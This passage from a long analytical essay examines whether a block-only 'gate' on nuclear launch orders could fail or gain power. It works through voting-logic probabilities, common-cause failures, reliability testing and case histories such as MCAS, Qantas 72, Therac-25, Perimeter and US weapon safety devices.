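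Some of the guidance seemed to rule out replacing a whole reactor protection system in this way. In November 2026, the NRC proposed removing that wording, which it said "gave a mistaken impression". The draft also clarifies that the qualitative assessments are meant to address software common-cause failure, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The comment period runs until about 20 December, after which the NRC will decide whether to adopt the changes.

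The 1984 diversity rule could also change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

The case for making digital upgrades easier is reasonable, because analog parts age and a digital system that checks itself can reveal a fault at once instead of at the next test. But judgement about software is hard to check against experience, because a program can run correctly for years before an input makes it fail. The designers of a nuclear gate would have even less experience to check their judgement against.

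## How do designers trade missed trips against spurious ones?

Designers balance missed trips against spurious ones through the voting logic, which sets how many channels must agree before a reactor trips. A Westinghouse reactor requires two of four. If one were enough, the reactor would be less likely to miss a trip, but a single faulty channel could shut it down. If all four had to agree, spurious trips would be very rare, but one failed channel could disable the protection.

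### Counting votes

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real demand and a 1% chance of voting to trip when nothing is wrong. For a reactor, the second figure would cover a period such as a year. For a gate on nuclear orders, both figures would apply to each order. Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

With 1-out-of-2 voting, the system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It trips spuriously if either channel does, with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Under 2-out-of-2 voting the two figures change places. A 2-out-of-3 system makes either error only if at least two channels are wrong:

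3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

| Voting logic | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.00059 |

Adding a second channel reduces one type of error, missed or spurious trips, but nearly doubles the other. Three channels with 2-out-of-3 voting make both about 34 times rarer than a single channel does. Going from 2-out-of-3 to 2-out-of-4 makes missed trips another 75 times rarer, but doubles spurious ones.

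Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule that a k-out-of-n system can tolerate n − k channels that fail to trip and k − 1 that trip spuriously. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so each extra channel lets the designer tolerate one more fault of one kind or the other. Reactor designers used their fourth channel to guard against missed trips. A government more afraid of blocking valid orders could choose 3-out-of-4, which would reverse the last row of the table.

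The right choice depends on how bad each error is and how often each could occur. Compared with a 2-out-of-2 gate, a 1-out-of-2 gate stops an extra 2% of invalid orders and blocks an extra 2% of valid ones. If one order in 100 is invalid, there are 99 valid orders for every invalid one, so the 1-out-of-2 gate is better only if passing an invalid order is more than 99 times as harmful as blocking a valid one. How the two harms compare is a political judgement, which engineers cannot make for the government.

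### Faults that stay hidden

The 1% chance of a miss comes mostly from undetected faults. Suppose a channel develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the channel is not working about 1% of the time. Testing twice as often would halve that.

If staff test all the channels on the same day, every channel is most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the next test. The formulas in Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, allow for this and give about 0.0004 for 2-out-of-3 and 0.000008 for 2-out-of-4. The 2-out-of-4 figure is therefore twice the one in the table, even though no fault has spread between channels.

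Faults that cause spurious trips are usually easier to find than faults that cause missed ones. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, assumes that most of them reveal themselves and that staff repair them before a second channel fails. But a nuclear gate would normally receive no orders, so a channel that would reject a valid order could stay faulty for years unnoticed. Tests would therefore have to look for both kinds of fault.

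### When channels fail together

Reactor records show that common-cause failures dominate in redundant equipment. The simplest way to include them is the *beta factor*, β, the share of a channel's failures that disable all the channels together. If β is 5% and each channel fails on 1% of demands, a shared cause disables every channel on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands, whatever the voting logic.

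| Voting logic | Failure on demand, independent channels | With 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.00077 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.00050 |

The fourth channel now cuts missed trips by only about a third. The 2-out-of-4 system fails more than 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and a fifth or sixth channel would hardly help.

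The assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel is crude. Losing two channels defeats 2-out-of-3 voting but not 2-out-of-4. A Norwegian method that Lundteigen describes therefore multiplies the shared part by 2.0 for 2-out-of-3 and by 1.1 for 2-out-of-4. The totals become about 0.0013 and 0.00055, so the fourth channel more than halves the misses, still far short of a 75-fold improvement. US nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed models of this kind, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*.

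Choosing β is a bigger problem. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended β factors of 11–20% for the main types of safety equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5–7%. Of the 795 hidden dangerous failures in the review, 211 (27%) belonged to a common-cause event. The results varied widely, and some installations had no such events for some types of equipment. With β at 15%, the shared part of the example rises to 0.0015, three times the figure in the table.

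*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor method to software. In the extreme case, where identical programs receive identical inputs, β for a programming error is 100% and every voting rule misses 1% of demands, the same as one channel.

### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main industrial standards for systems like these. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. Both rate each protective function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL):

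| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These ranges apply to functions that face less than about one demand a year. Functions that act more often have limits on dangerous failures per hour instead. Designers work backwards from the risk they will accept. If a demand arises once a year and they will accept at most one accident in 200 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 200, which falls in the SIL 2 range.

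The rating covers the whole chain from sensor to final action. One of Lundteigen's examples has three sensors with 2-out-of-3 voting, one logic unit, and two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. Without common causes, it fails on 0.00075 of demands. With a β of 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves, the figure is 0.0022, and the valves' shared failures alone account for 0.0013 of it. (Lundteigen puts both results in SIL 2, but by the standard's own table the first belongs in SIL 3, so common causes cost the function a whole level.)

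*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that IEC 61508 also sets a minimum amount of redundancy and requires stricter working methods at higher levels, because calculations can be too optimistic. In the 2003 edition of the process standard, IEC (2003) told designers to avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Railway signalling does use SIL 4, but Lundteigen considers anything better than one failure in 100,000 demands unrealistic. The figure calculated for 2-out-of-4 voting, assuming independent failures, is beyond that limit at one in 250,000.

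Engineers can also grade functions on a similar scale for spurious trips, the *spurious trip level*, but neither standard defines the levels. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each function, but doesn't set the number. Ye writes that safety engineers often overlook this requirement, and that neither standard gives formulas for calculating the rate. He considers spurious trips a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because operators may bypass a system that trips too often, and people can make mistakes while restarting a plant.

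IEC 61508 classes spurious trips as "safe failures", and one of its rules gives credit for them. The redundancy a device needs depends partly on its *safe failure fraction*, the share of its failures that are either safe or quickly detected. If a device has 25 hidden dangerous failures for every 75 safe or detected ones, its fraction is 75%. Another 225 spurious trips would raise the fraction to 92%. For complex equipment without redundancy, that is enough to move from SIL 1 to SIL 2, although the device is no less likely to miss a demand.

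In a nuclear gate, a spurious trip blocks a valid order, so this rule would reward a harmful error. The gate's designers would need separate limits for missed and spurious trips, and could not count either as safe.

### How often would a block be right?

Even a gate that met both limits could be wrong in many of its blocks. Suppose a gate blocks 99% of invalid orders and wrongly blocks 1% of valid ones. If half of the orders that reach it are invalid, 99% of its blocks are correct, but that share falls as invalid orders become rarer.

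Now suppose only one order in 100 is invalid. Of 10,000 orders, 100 are invalid, and the gate blocks 99 of them. The other 9,900 are valid, and the gate blocks 1% of those, which is also 99. Only half of its 198 blocks are therefore correct. If only one order in 10,000 were invalid, about 1% of its blocks would be correct.

In the notation of the one-way argument, where w is the share of orders that are invalid, f the share of invalid orders passed and s the share of valid orders blocked, the chance that a block is correct is

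w(1 − f) / [w(1 − f) + (1 − w)s].

Nobody knows w for nuclear orders, and it would change with circumstances. An order that arrived on a quiet day would be more suspicious than one that arrived after a nuclear attack. A gate with the same error rates could therefore be almost always right in one situation and usually wrong in another. An officer deciding whether to override a block would have to judge which situation this was.

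Reducing false blocks does the most to raise the share of blocks that are correct. For 99% of blocks to be correct when one order in 100 is invalid, the gate must wrongly block no more than about one valid order in 10,000. Two independent gates of the original kind could achieve this if both had to agree before blocking, since each wrongly blocks 1% of valid orders and 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.0001. But if 5% of each gate's false blocks had a shared cause, only about 94% of blocks would be correct.

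### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing could show that a gate blocks fewer than one valid order in 10,000, but it would take many trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A clean run of n trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about

3/n.

A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

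Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation has a much stricter standard for its most serious failures, which must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting a claim at that level by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop, so the claim must also rest on analysis of the design.

A nuclear gate would need tests with both valid and invalid orders, because a device that never blocked anything would pass every test with valid orders. Its settings would have to stay the same for both sets of tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass this kind of test.

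*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after an error has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. With one error on the record, the simple bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the gate would need about 47,000 trials in total. If the error came on trial 1,000, starting again would need only 31,000.

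### Where the assumptions would fail

A computer could quickly send 30,000 simulated messages to a code-checking gate, so the number need not be an obstacle. But 30,000 full exercises with crews and communications would take 82 years at one a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 30,000 messages were minor variations on 300 scenarios, and the gate treated all variations of a scenario alike, they would provide only as much evidence as 300 trials, and the bound would be 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this problem for a nuclear power station's protection system. It concludes that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

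Each kind of test case should also appear as often as it would in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this for randomly generated inputs and calls it matching the "operational profile". Testers can estimate such a profile from a power station's operating records, but there are no such records for wartime nuclear orders, so they would have to guess. Exercise messages probably also differ from real orders in some way, because crews must not act on them, and a gate could handle the two differently.

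The profile is even less useful against an adversary. A flaw that affects one message in a million would almost certainly not appear in 30,000 random trials, but someone who knew about it could send that message every time.

Some faults appear only when the whole system is under strain. Lundteigen points out that a plant can test its shut-off valves individually but may be unable to test them all closing together, when they would all draw on the same hydraulic or air supply at once. Similarly, a government could test individual links in its command network, but it could not test the whole network under nuclear attack.

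The channels would be hard to keep independent, because several checks on an order might use the same codes, warning sensors, communications links or maintenance staff. A β of 5% or 15% reflects accidental failures, but an attacker would look for a single cause that disables every channel. If the gate blocks orders when it loses a signal, a nuclear attack could damage all the channels and so block a valid order just when a leader had reason to send one. The average rate of spurious trips would then badly understate the rate during an attack, when it matters most.

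## How does a layer built only to stop things gain power or lose it?

The one-way argument holds only if a gate does nothing but block, people upstream behave as before, and the weapons stay where they are when no order arrives. Any error rate applies only while the gate is switched on. All of these conditions can fail, and most have failed in other industries. Engineers have expanded a system's powers after its first safety reviews, staff have relied on safeguards that were not there, and manufacturers and operators have removed barriers that worked. The Soviet Union also built a nuclear system in which silence from the capital could help trigger retaliation.

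### MCAS: a small correction that grew

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Airliners do not normally fly in the conditions where MCAS was needed, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022).

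MCAS relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, which becomes large near a stall. The original design acted only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing then extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, as the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes.

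Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots used their trim switches to bring it back up, they also reset MCAS, which could then act again.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. A faulty reading had activated MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators found four nose-down movements and identified a false reading from a single sensor as the cause.

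Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a military tanker, the KC-46. The redesign after the crashes brought the airliner's version closer to it:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensors used** | At least two | One | Two; MCAS ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| **Movements** | One per activation | Repeated | One per high-angle event |
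| **Strength** | Limited, so pilots could counteract it | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited, so pilots keep enough control with the column alone |

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the redesigned system does not act when they disagree. This 2-out-of-2 design leads to more missed activations but fewer false ones.

### How the change escaped notice

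In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. In March 2016, on the day managers approved a redesign that made MCAS stronger, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

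Boeing replied that it had told regulators about MCAS many times, had called it new, and had informed them of its wider operating range. FAA staff also saw the expanded version in flight tests. This is compatible with an international panel of regulators' conclusion that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel also found that the certification plans did not describe the expansion to lower speeds.

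Boeing also had evidence of the danger from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's analysis followed FAA guidance that pilots would react within three seconds. It did not examine repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators.

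A limit on each movement did little to limit the total, because the movements could repeat. Two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees would move the stabilizer by 5 degrees, more than eight times the original limit. A nuclear gate could gain power in the same way. Suppose its designers let it hold an order for ten minutes so that staff can check it. If officers resend the order and each attempt starts a new ten-minute hold, the gate can block the order indefinitely, even though it was designed only to delay it. To prevent this, the designers would have to limit the total delay.

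### Qantas 72: protection that acted on false data

On Qantas flight 72, the protection did what its designers had intended, with no late expansion, but it responded to a danger that did not exist. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down and threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, records at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

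The aircraft had three units that reported the angle of attack, and its flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the middle of the three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's reading stayed that far off for a full second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without this check. Unit 1 was sending brief false values, or spikes. According to ATSB, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could defeat the check. The first started the waiting period, and the second arrived just as that period ended.

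The true angle was about 2.1 degrees and most of the spikes read 50.6, so the average was

(2.1 + 50.6) / 2 ≈ 26.4 degrees.

The stall protection would have switched off at a reading above 30 degrees, but this one was 26.4. The middle of the three readings would have stayed near 2.1. Airbus had avoided using the middle value because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on one side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong even though the third sensor was correct.

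Two functions then responded to the false angle. One could move the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, by about 4 degrees and the other by 6. The computers added the two commands, so the functions could together move the elevators by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost immediately, but the elevators took one to two seconds to start following his input.

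Airbus had built in limits that kept the worst case from being much worse. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject a faulty unit after one second. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the crew did nothing.

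ATSB knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It records that Airbus has since changed the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. The unit had behaved similarly in 2006, when maintenance staff tested it, found no fault, and returned the aircraft to service. The trigger remains unknown, which limited what the unit's manufacturer could do to prevent a recurrence.

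### Limiting what a gate can do

MCAS and the Airbus functions commanded movements, so neither was a veto-only layer. Their history is still relevant because the word "protection" describes a system's purpose without limiting what it can do, and a nuclear gate could acquire active powers under the same label. For example, a government might let the gate save time by forwarding orders that pass its checks, or let it send crews a corrected version of a faulty order. Either change might seem like a small improvement to a safety device.

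The strongest countermeasure is a limited actuator, equipment that can physically perform only the permitted action, such as the London Underground's mechanical stop. A nuclear gate could similarly be a switch that breaks a circuit, with no transmitter and no access to launch codes. No software fault could then make it produce a launch order. It could still block orders any number of times, so it would also need a cap on total delay.

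Change control, the other main countermeasure, requires engineers to reassess a system before they alter it. It failed on the 737 MAX even though people largely followed the process. The international panel found that the rules for modified aircraft adequately covered individual changes but not their cumulative effects. The FAA's draft review after the first crash identified gaps in Boeing's information but no "noncompliances". For the redesign, the FAA made all the compliance findings itself instead of delegating some to Boeing, and both organisations tested the new limits in simulators and in flight.

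Some experts told a US government committee that certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that "utterly incorrect". Whoever is right, a nuclear gate would need a rule requiring a full review whenever the gate's authority grows, even if the code change is small. Secrecy would make that rule harder to enforce, because fewer outsiders could notice if a change was misdescribed.

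### When people rely on the barrier

People may also check less carefully because they expect a barrier to catch their mistakes. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked a colleague what would happen if MCAS received a faulty angle of attack. The colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such safeguard and did not shut down in either crash.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 on how people rely on automated aids. Volunteers monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a highly reliable but imperfect computer that pointed out events needing a response. When the computer missed an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for people who had only the instruments, although both groups could see the same information.

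When the computer stayed silent, the users assumed nothing was wrong. Officers in a nuclear chain of command could similarly take the absence of a veto as approval. Most of the users were student volunteers, and launch crews have far more training and more at stake. But the US train crews who relied too much on positive train control were also professionals.

A gate could add no protection if staff relax because of it. Suppose impostors try to send 1,000 forged orders and staff catch 99% of them, so 10 get through. Adding a gate that passes one forged order in ten would reduce that to 1. But if the staff then relax and catch only 90%, 100 forged orders reach the gate and 10 pass, as many as before the gate was added.

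The result is worse for errors that the gate cannot detect. Suppose staff also catch 99% of 1,000 false alarms before they lead to an authentic order. A gate that checks only codes would pass all 10 remaining orders. If staff trusted the gate to catch false alarms as well, and so caught only 90% themselves, 100 orders would pass. The gate would then have made nuclear use from a false alarm ten times as likely, even though it can only block orders.

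Adding a second person may not prevent these errors. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made them as often as individuals did. Training about the danger reduced how often people followed wrong advice from the computer, but not how often they missed an event it had failed to flag. The second kind of error is the one that matters when a gate does not issue a veto.

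A better approach may be to withhold the gate's result until staff have recorded their own judgment, and never to display a pass as "approved". Managers could also insert invalid orders into exercises and measure how many the staff catch without the gate. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This can both maintain and measure vigilance, but in a nuclear network someone might mistake the test for a real order, so exercises would have to run on equipment that cannot reach the weapons.

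### Therac-25: the interlocks that disappeared

In the cases so far, the protective layer stayed in place, but the makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, left out a layer that had protected patients on earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents at least six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which severely injured or killed the patients.

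The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. If the strong beam came on with the target out of the way, it could hit the patient directly. Hardware interlocks prevented this on the earlier Therac-20, but the manufacturer relied on software alone for the Therac-25. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) notes that no separate circuit could catch a software error.

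The Therac-20 had one of the same software errors as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance that blew fuses. The interlocks protected patients but also hid how serious the fault was. Engineers who looked only at the injury record might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the software was safe and the interlocks were unnecessary.

Operators had also learned to continue after a stop. The Therac-25 often paused treatment and displayed an unexplained malfunction number, and the operator could resume by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic recalled seeing about 40 faults of one type on some days. Nearly all of them were harmless, but in one case an operator resumed after an overdose and gave the patient a second one.

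After the Therac-25 accidents, the manufacturer added a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It can stop the beam even if nobody foresaw the particular software error. Leveson and Turner also found that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual, because in most computer-related accidents the software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong or incomplete.

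The industry did not fully adopt the lesson. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a review of practice 30 years later, reports that software still often replaces standard hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapon systems. Where hardware backups remain, software often controls them, so one error could disable both the main system and its backup.

### Bypassing as a routine

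Therac-25's designers removed a barrier from every machine at once, but elsewhere workers remove barriers one at a time because they interfere with the job. A survey of metalworking firms, published by Germany's statutory accident insurers in 2006, estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on machines, either permanently or from time to time, and linked about a quarter of machinery accidents to the practice. These are survey estimates, not counts from inspections, so the true figures could be quite different. But if the rate is anywhere near 37%, bypassing is ordinary behaviour rather than the work of a few reckless people.

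Workers often have practical reasons for defeating a machine guard. The guard may block their view of the work, slow production, or make the machine impossible to set up. Punishing workers leaves those reasons in place, so designers also try to remove the incentive, for example by adding a slow setup mode that works with the guard open. Safety equipment can also be out of use without anyone having meant to defeat it, as at Southall.

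Bypasses can quickly come to dominate a system's reliability. Suppose a gate in working order passes one invalid order in 1,000, but staff bypass it for 1% of the time, or less than four days a year. Its overall failure probability is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or about one in 91. Making the gate itself ten times better would only improve this to about one in 99. Even a gate that was out of service as rarely as US positive train control, for about 0.21% of the time, would be off for roughly 18 hours a year.

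The calculation assumes that bypasses and invalid orders occur independently, but they might not. Leaders who feared that a spurious trip would prevent retaliation could order crews to bypass the gate at the start of a crisis, when false alarms and confused orders would be most likely. An insider could also wait for a maintenance period.

The usual countermeasures are a locked switch, a second person's approval, an automatic time limit and a log of every bypass. Logs such as the reports that US railroads must file give regulators a chance to spot a pattern, but a log that nobody acts on would be as little use as the track-circuit alarms that Washington Metro staff dismissed.

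Time limits may work better because they restore protection without anyone having to remember to do it. A bypass of the gate could expire after an hour unless two officers renewed it. The log should also record orders that the gate blocked correctly, because a barrier can seem unnecessary when nobody sees it work, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 might have. For nuclear forces the log would be sensitive, since an adversary or an insider could learn from it when the gate tended to be off.

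### When blocking steers the outcome

A gate can cause harm even if it only blocks actions and nobody relies on it too much or bypasses it, because blocking one action can make another more likely. Suppose a president who feels bound to respond to an attack has prepared a limited strike and a much larger one. If the gate blocks the limited strike because of a fault in its target data, the president may order the larger one. That would not count as an increase under the one-way argument, which is based on how often someone uses a nuclear weapon, but far more people would die.

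The effect is strongest when the gate leaves only one option. If that option is to do nothing, the outcome is restraint, unless the weapons will fire if no one intervenes. In that case, a layer that can only block favours launch, because it can block the order to stop.

Let q be the chance that leaders send an order to stop in time, and s the chance that the gate wrongly blocks it. The chance of use is then

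1 − q(1 − s),

which rises as s rises. If q is 99%, the chance of use without the gate is 1%. A gate that blocks one valid order in 100 nearly doubles it, to 1.99%. With a normal default, the same spurious trip would have prevented a launch. Someone who controlled the gate and chose to withhold the stop order would in effect be starting the attack.

### Perimeter: what silence from Moscow could do

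The closest known example in a nuclear arsenal is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leaders.

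Moscow has published little about the design, so outsiders know the details mainly from former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them. These accounts generally say that leaders had to activate the system in a crisis and that a small crew in a bunker made the final decision. In this version, silence changed who could order a launch but did not trigger one. Popular descriptions of a machine that would fire by itself go beyond this evidence.

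That is still enough to weaken the third assumption of the one-way argument. If a gate on Moscow's communications had failed and cut the link, that failure could have met one of the conditions for transferring authority. It could not have met the other, signs of a nuclear attack, but a false alarm might have. Two faults that are each harmless under a normal default could therefore have combined to leave the decision to an officer who could not consult anyone above him.

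A serious argument for such a system is that leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the danger of a mistaken launch by Moscow while increasing the danger from a lost connection. Nobody outside Russia has enough information to say which effect was larger.

### Why a state might want a threat it cannot stop

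A state could also reverse the default to make its threats more convincing. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power may be suicidal, so the target can reasonably doubt the threat. An automated system removes the leader's chance to back out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this makes a threat more convincing by surveying more than 100 current members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public.

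Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Humans controlled the launch in one version, while a randomly chosen group read another in which an automated system would launch the attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Members of the public who read the automated version were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. Members of Parliament who read it were 9 points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the threat more believable.

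The public result is fairly strong, because with about 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a 13-point gap. The parliamentary result is much weaker, because with about 50 in each group, a 9-point gap could easily arise by chance. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and suggest that the members may have backed down because the automated threat made them less certain about the risk. Participants knew that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponent that it was not bluffing.

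Even a small advantage might tempt a state that was losing a war or feared a strike on its leaders. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter such a strike. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would reduce the fear that leads states to want such systems. They also recommend a legally binding ban, though they accept that verifying it might be impossible.

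A lock that rejects every order to stop could make an automated threat irrevocable. A ban on machines that launch weapons might not cover this lock, because it would never start anything. For the same reason, it would literally count as a veto-only layer. The definition of a veto-only layer is therefore safe only if it also specifies which orders the layer may block.

The engineering countermeasure is to design the system so that any lost signal results in no nuclear use, and to test this by cutting each link in turn. Strategic Air Command's turn-back procedure for bombers followed this rule. Orders to stop or stand down should also travel by a path that does not pass through the gate. Engineers can build a restrictive default into a computer system, as they did for the signalling on High Speed 1. But cutting links one at a time would not test every combination of failures, and a state that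 wanted its threats to be irrevocable would have no reason to run the test.

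## What blocking devices do nuclear arsenals already carry?

Nuclear weapons already carry several barriers that can stop a detonation but cannot start one. Most public information about them concerns American weapons. An *environmental sensing device* keeps a weapon inert until it has gone through its expected flight. A *strong link* is a rugged switch that keeps electricity away from the firing circuits until it receives a special signal. A *weak link* is a part that breaks early in an accident and without which the weapon cannot explode. A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its controls.

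| Barrier | What it blocks | What it cannot detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensing device | Detonation in storage or transport | Whether anyone ordered the flight | Usually leaves the weapon inert, but an accident can imitate a flight |
| Strong link | Stray electricity | Whether the sender of the correct signal had authority | Usually stays locked, but extreme heat or force can destroy it |
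| Weak link | Detonation after severe damage, such as a fire | Orders or intentions | Leaves the weapon permanently unusable |
| PAL | Use by people without the code | A stolen code, or a valid order based on a false alarm | Usually stays locked |
| Two-person rule | Action by one person | Two people who share a mistake or a plan | An absence or refusal stops the action, but people can ignore the rule |

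### From separate cores to sensing devices

Early bombs had a simpler barrier. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it late, often during flight to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate protection against a nuclear detonation, because the weapon did not exist until someone assembled it. But assembly took time, and nobody could insert a capsule into a missile in flight. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside, so safety came to depend on switches.

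Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, developed many of those switches. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the first environmental sensing devices to 1958. One example is a switch that closes only after the acceleration of a missile launch. *nuclear safety* (computer.rip, 2023) describes how a modified W25 warhead gained such a device.

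A sensing device works only if the weapon's journey is distinctive, so it cannot work on demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand. It also cannot distinguish an ordered launch from an unauthorised one, because both produce the same acceleration.

### Goldsboro: an accident that resembled an attack

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 Sandia review of what happened inside the first bomb:

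1. The twisting bomb bay pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. This armed a generator.
2. As the bomb fell out, a cable came free and the generator supplied power.
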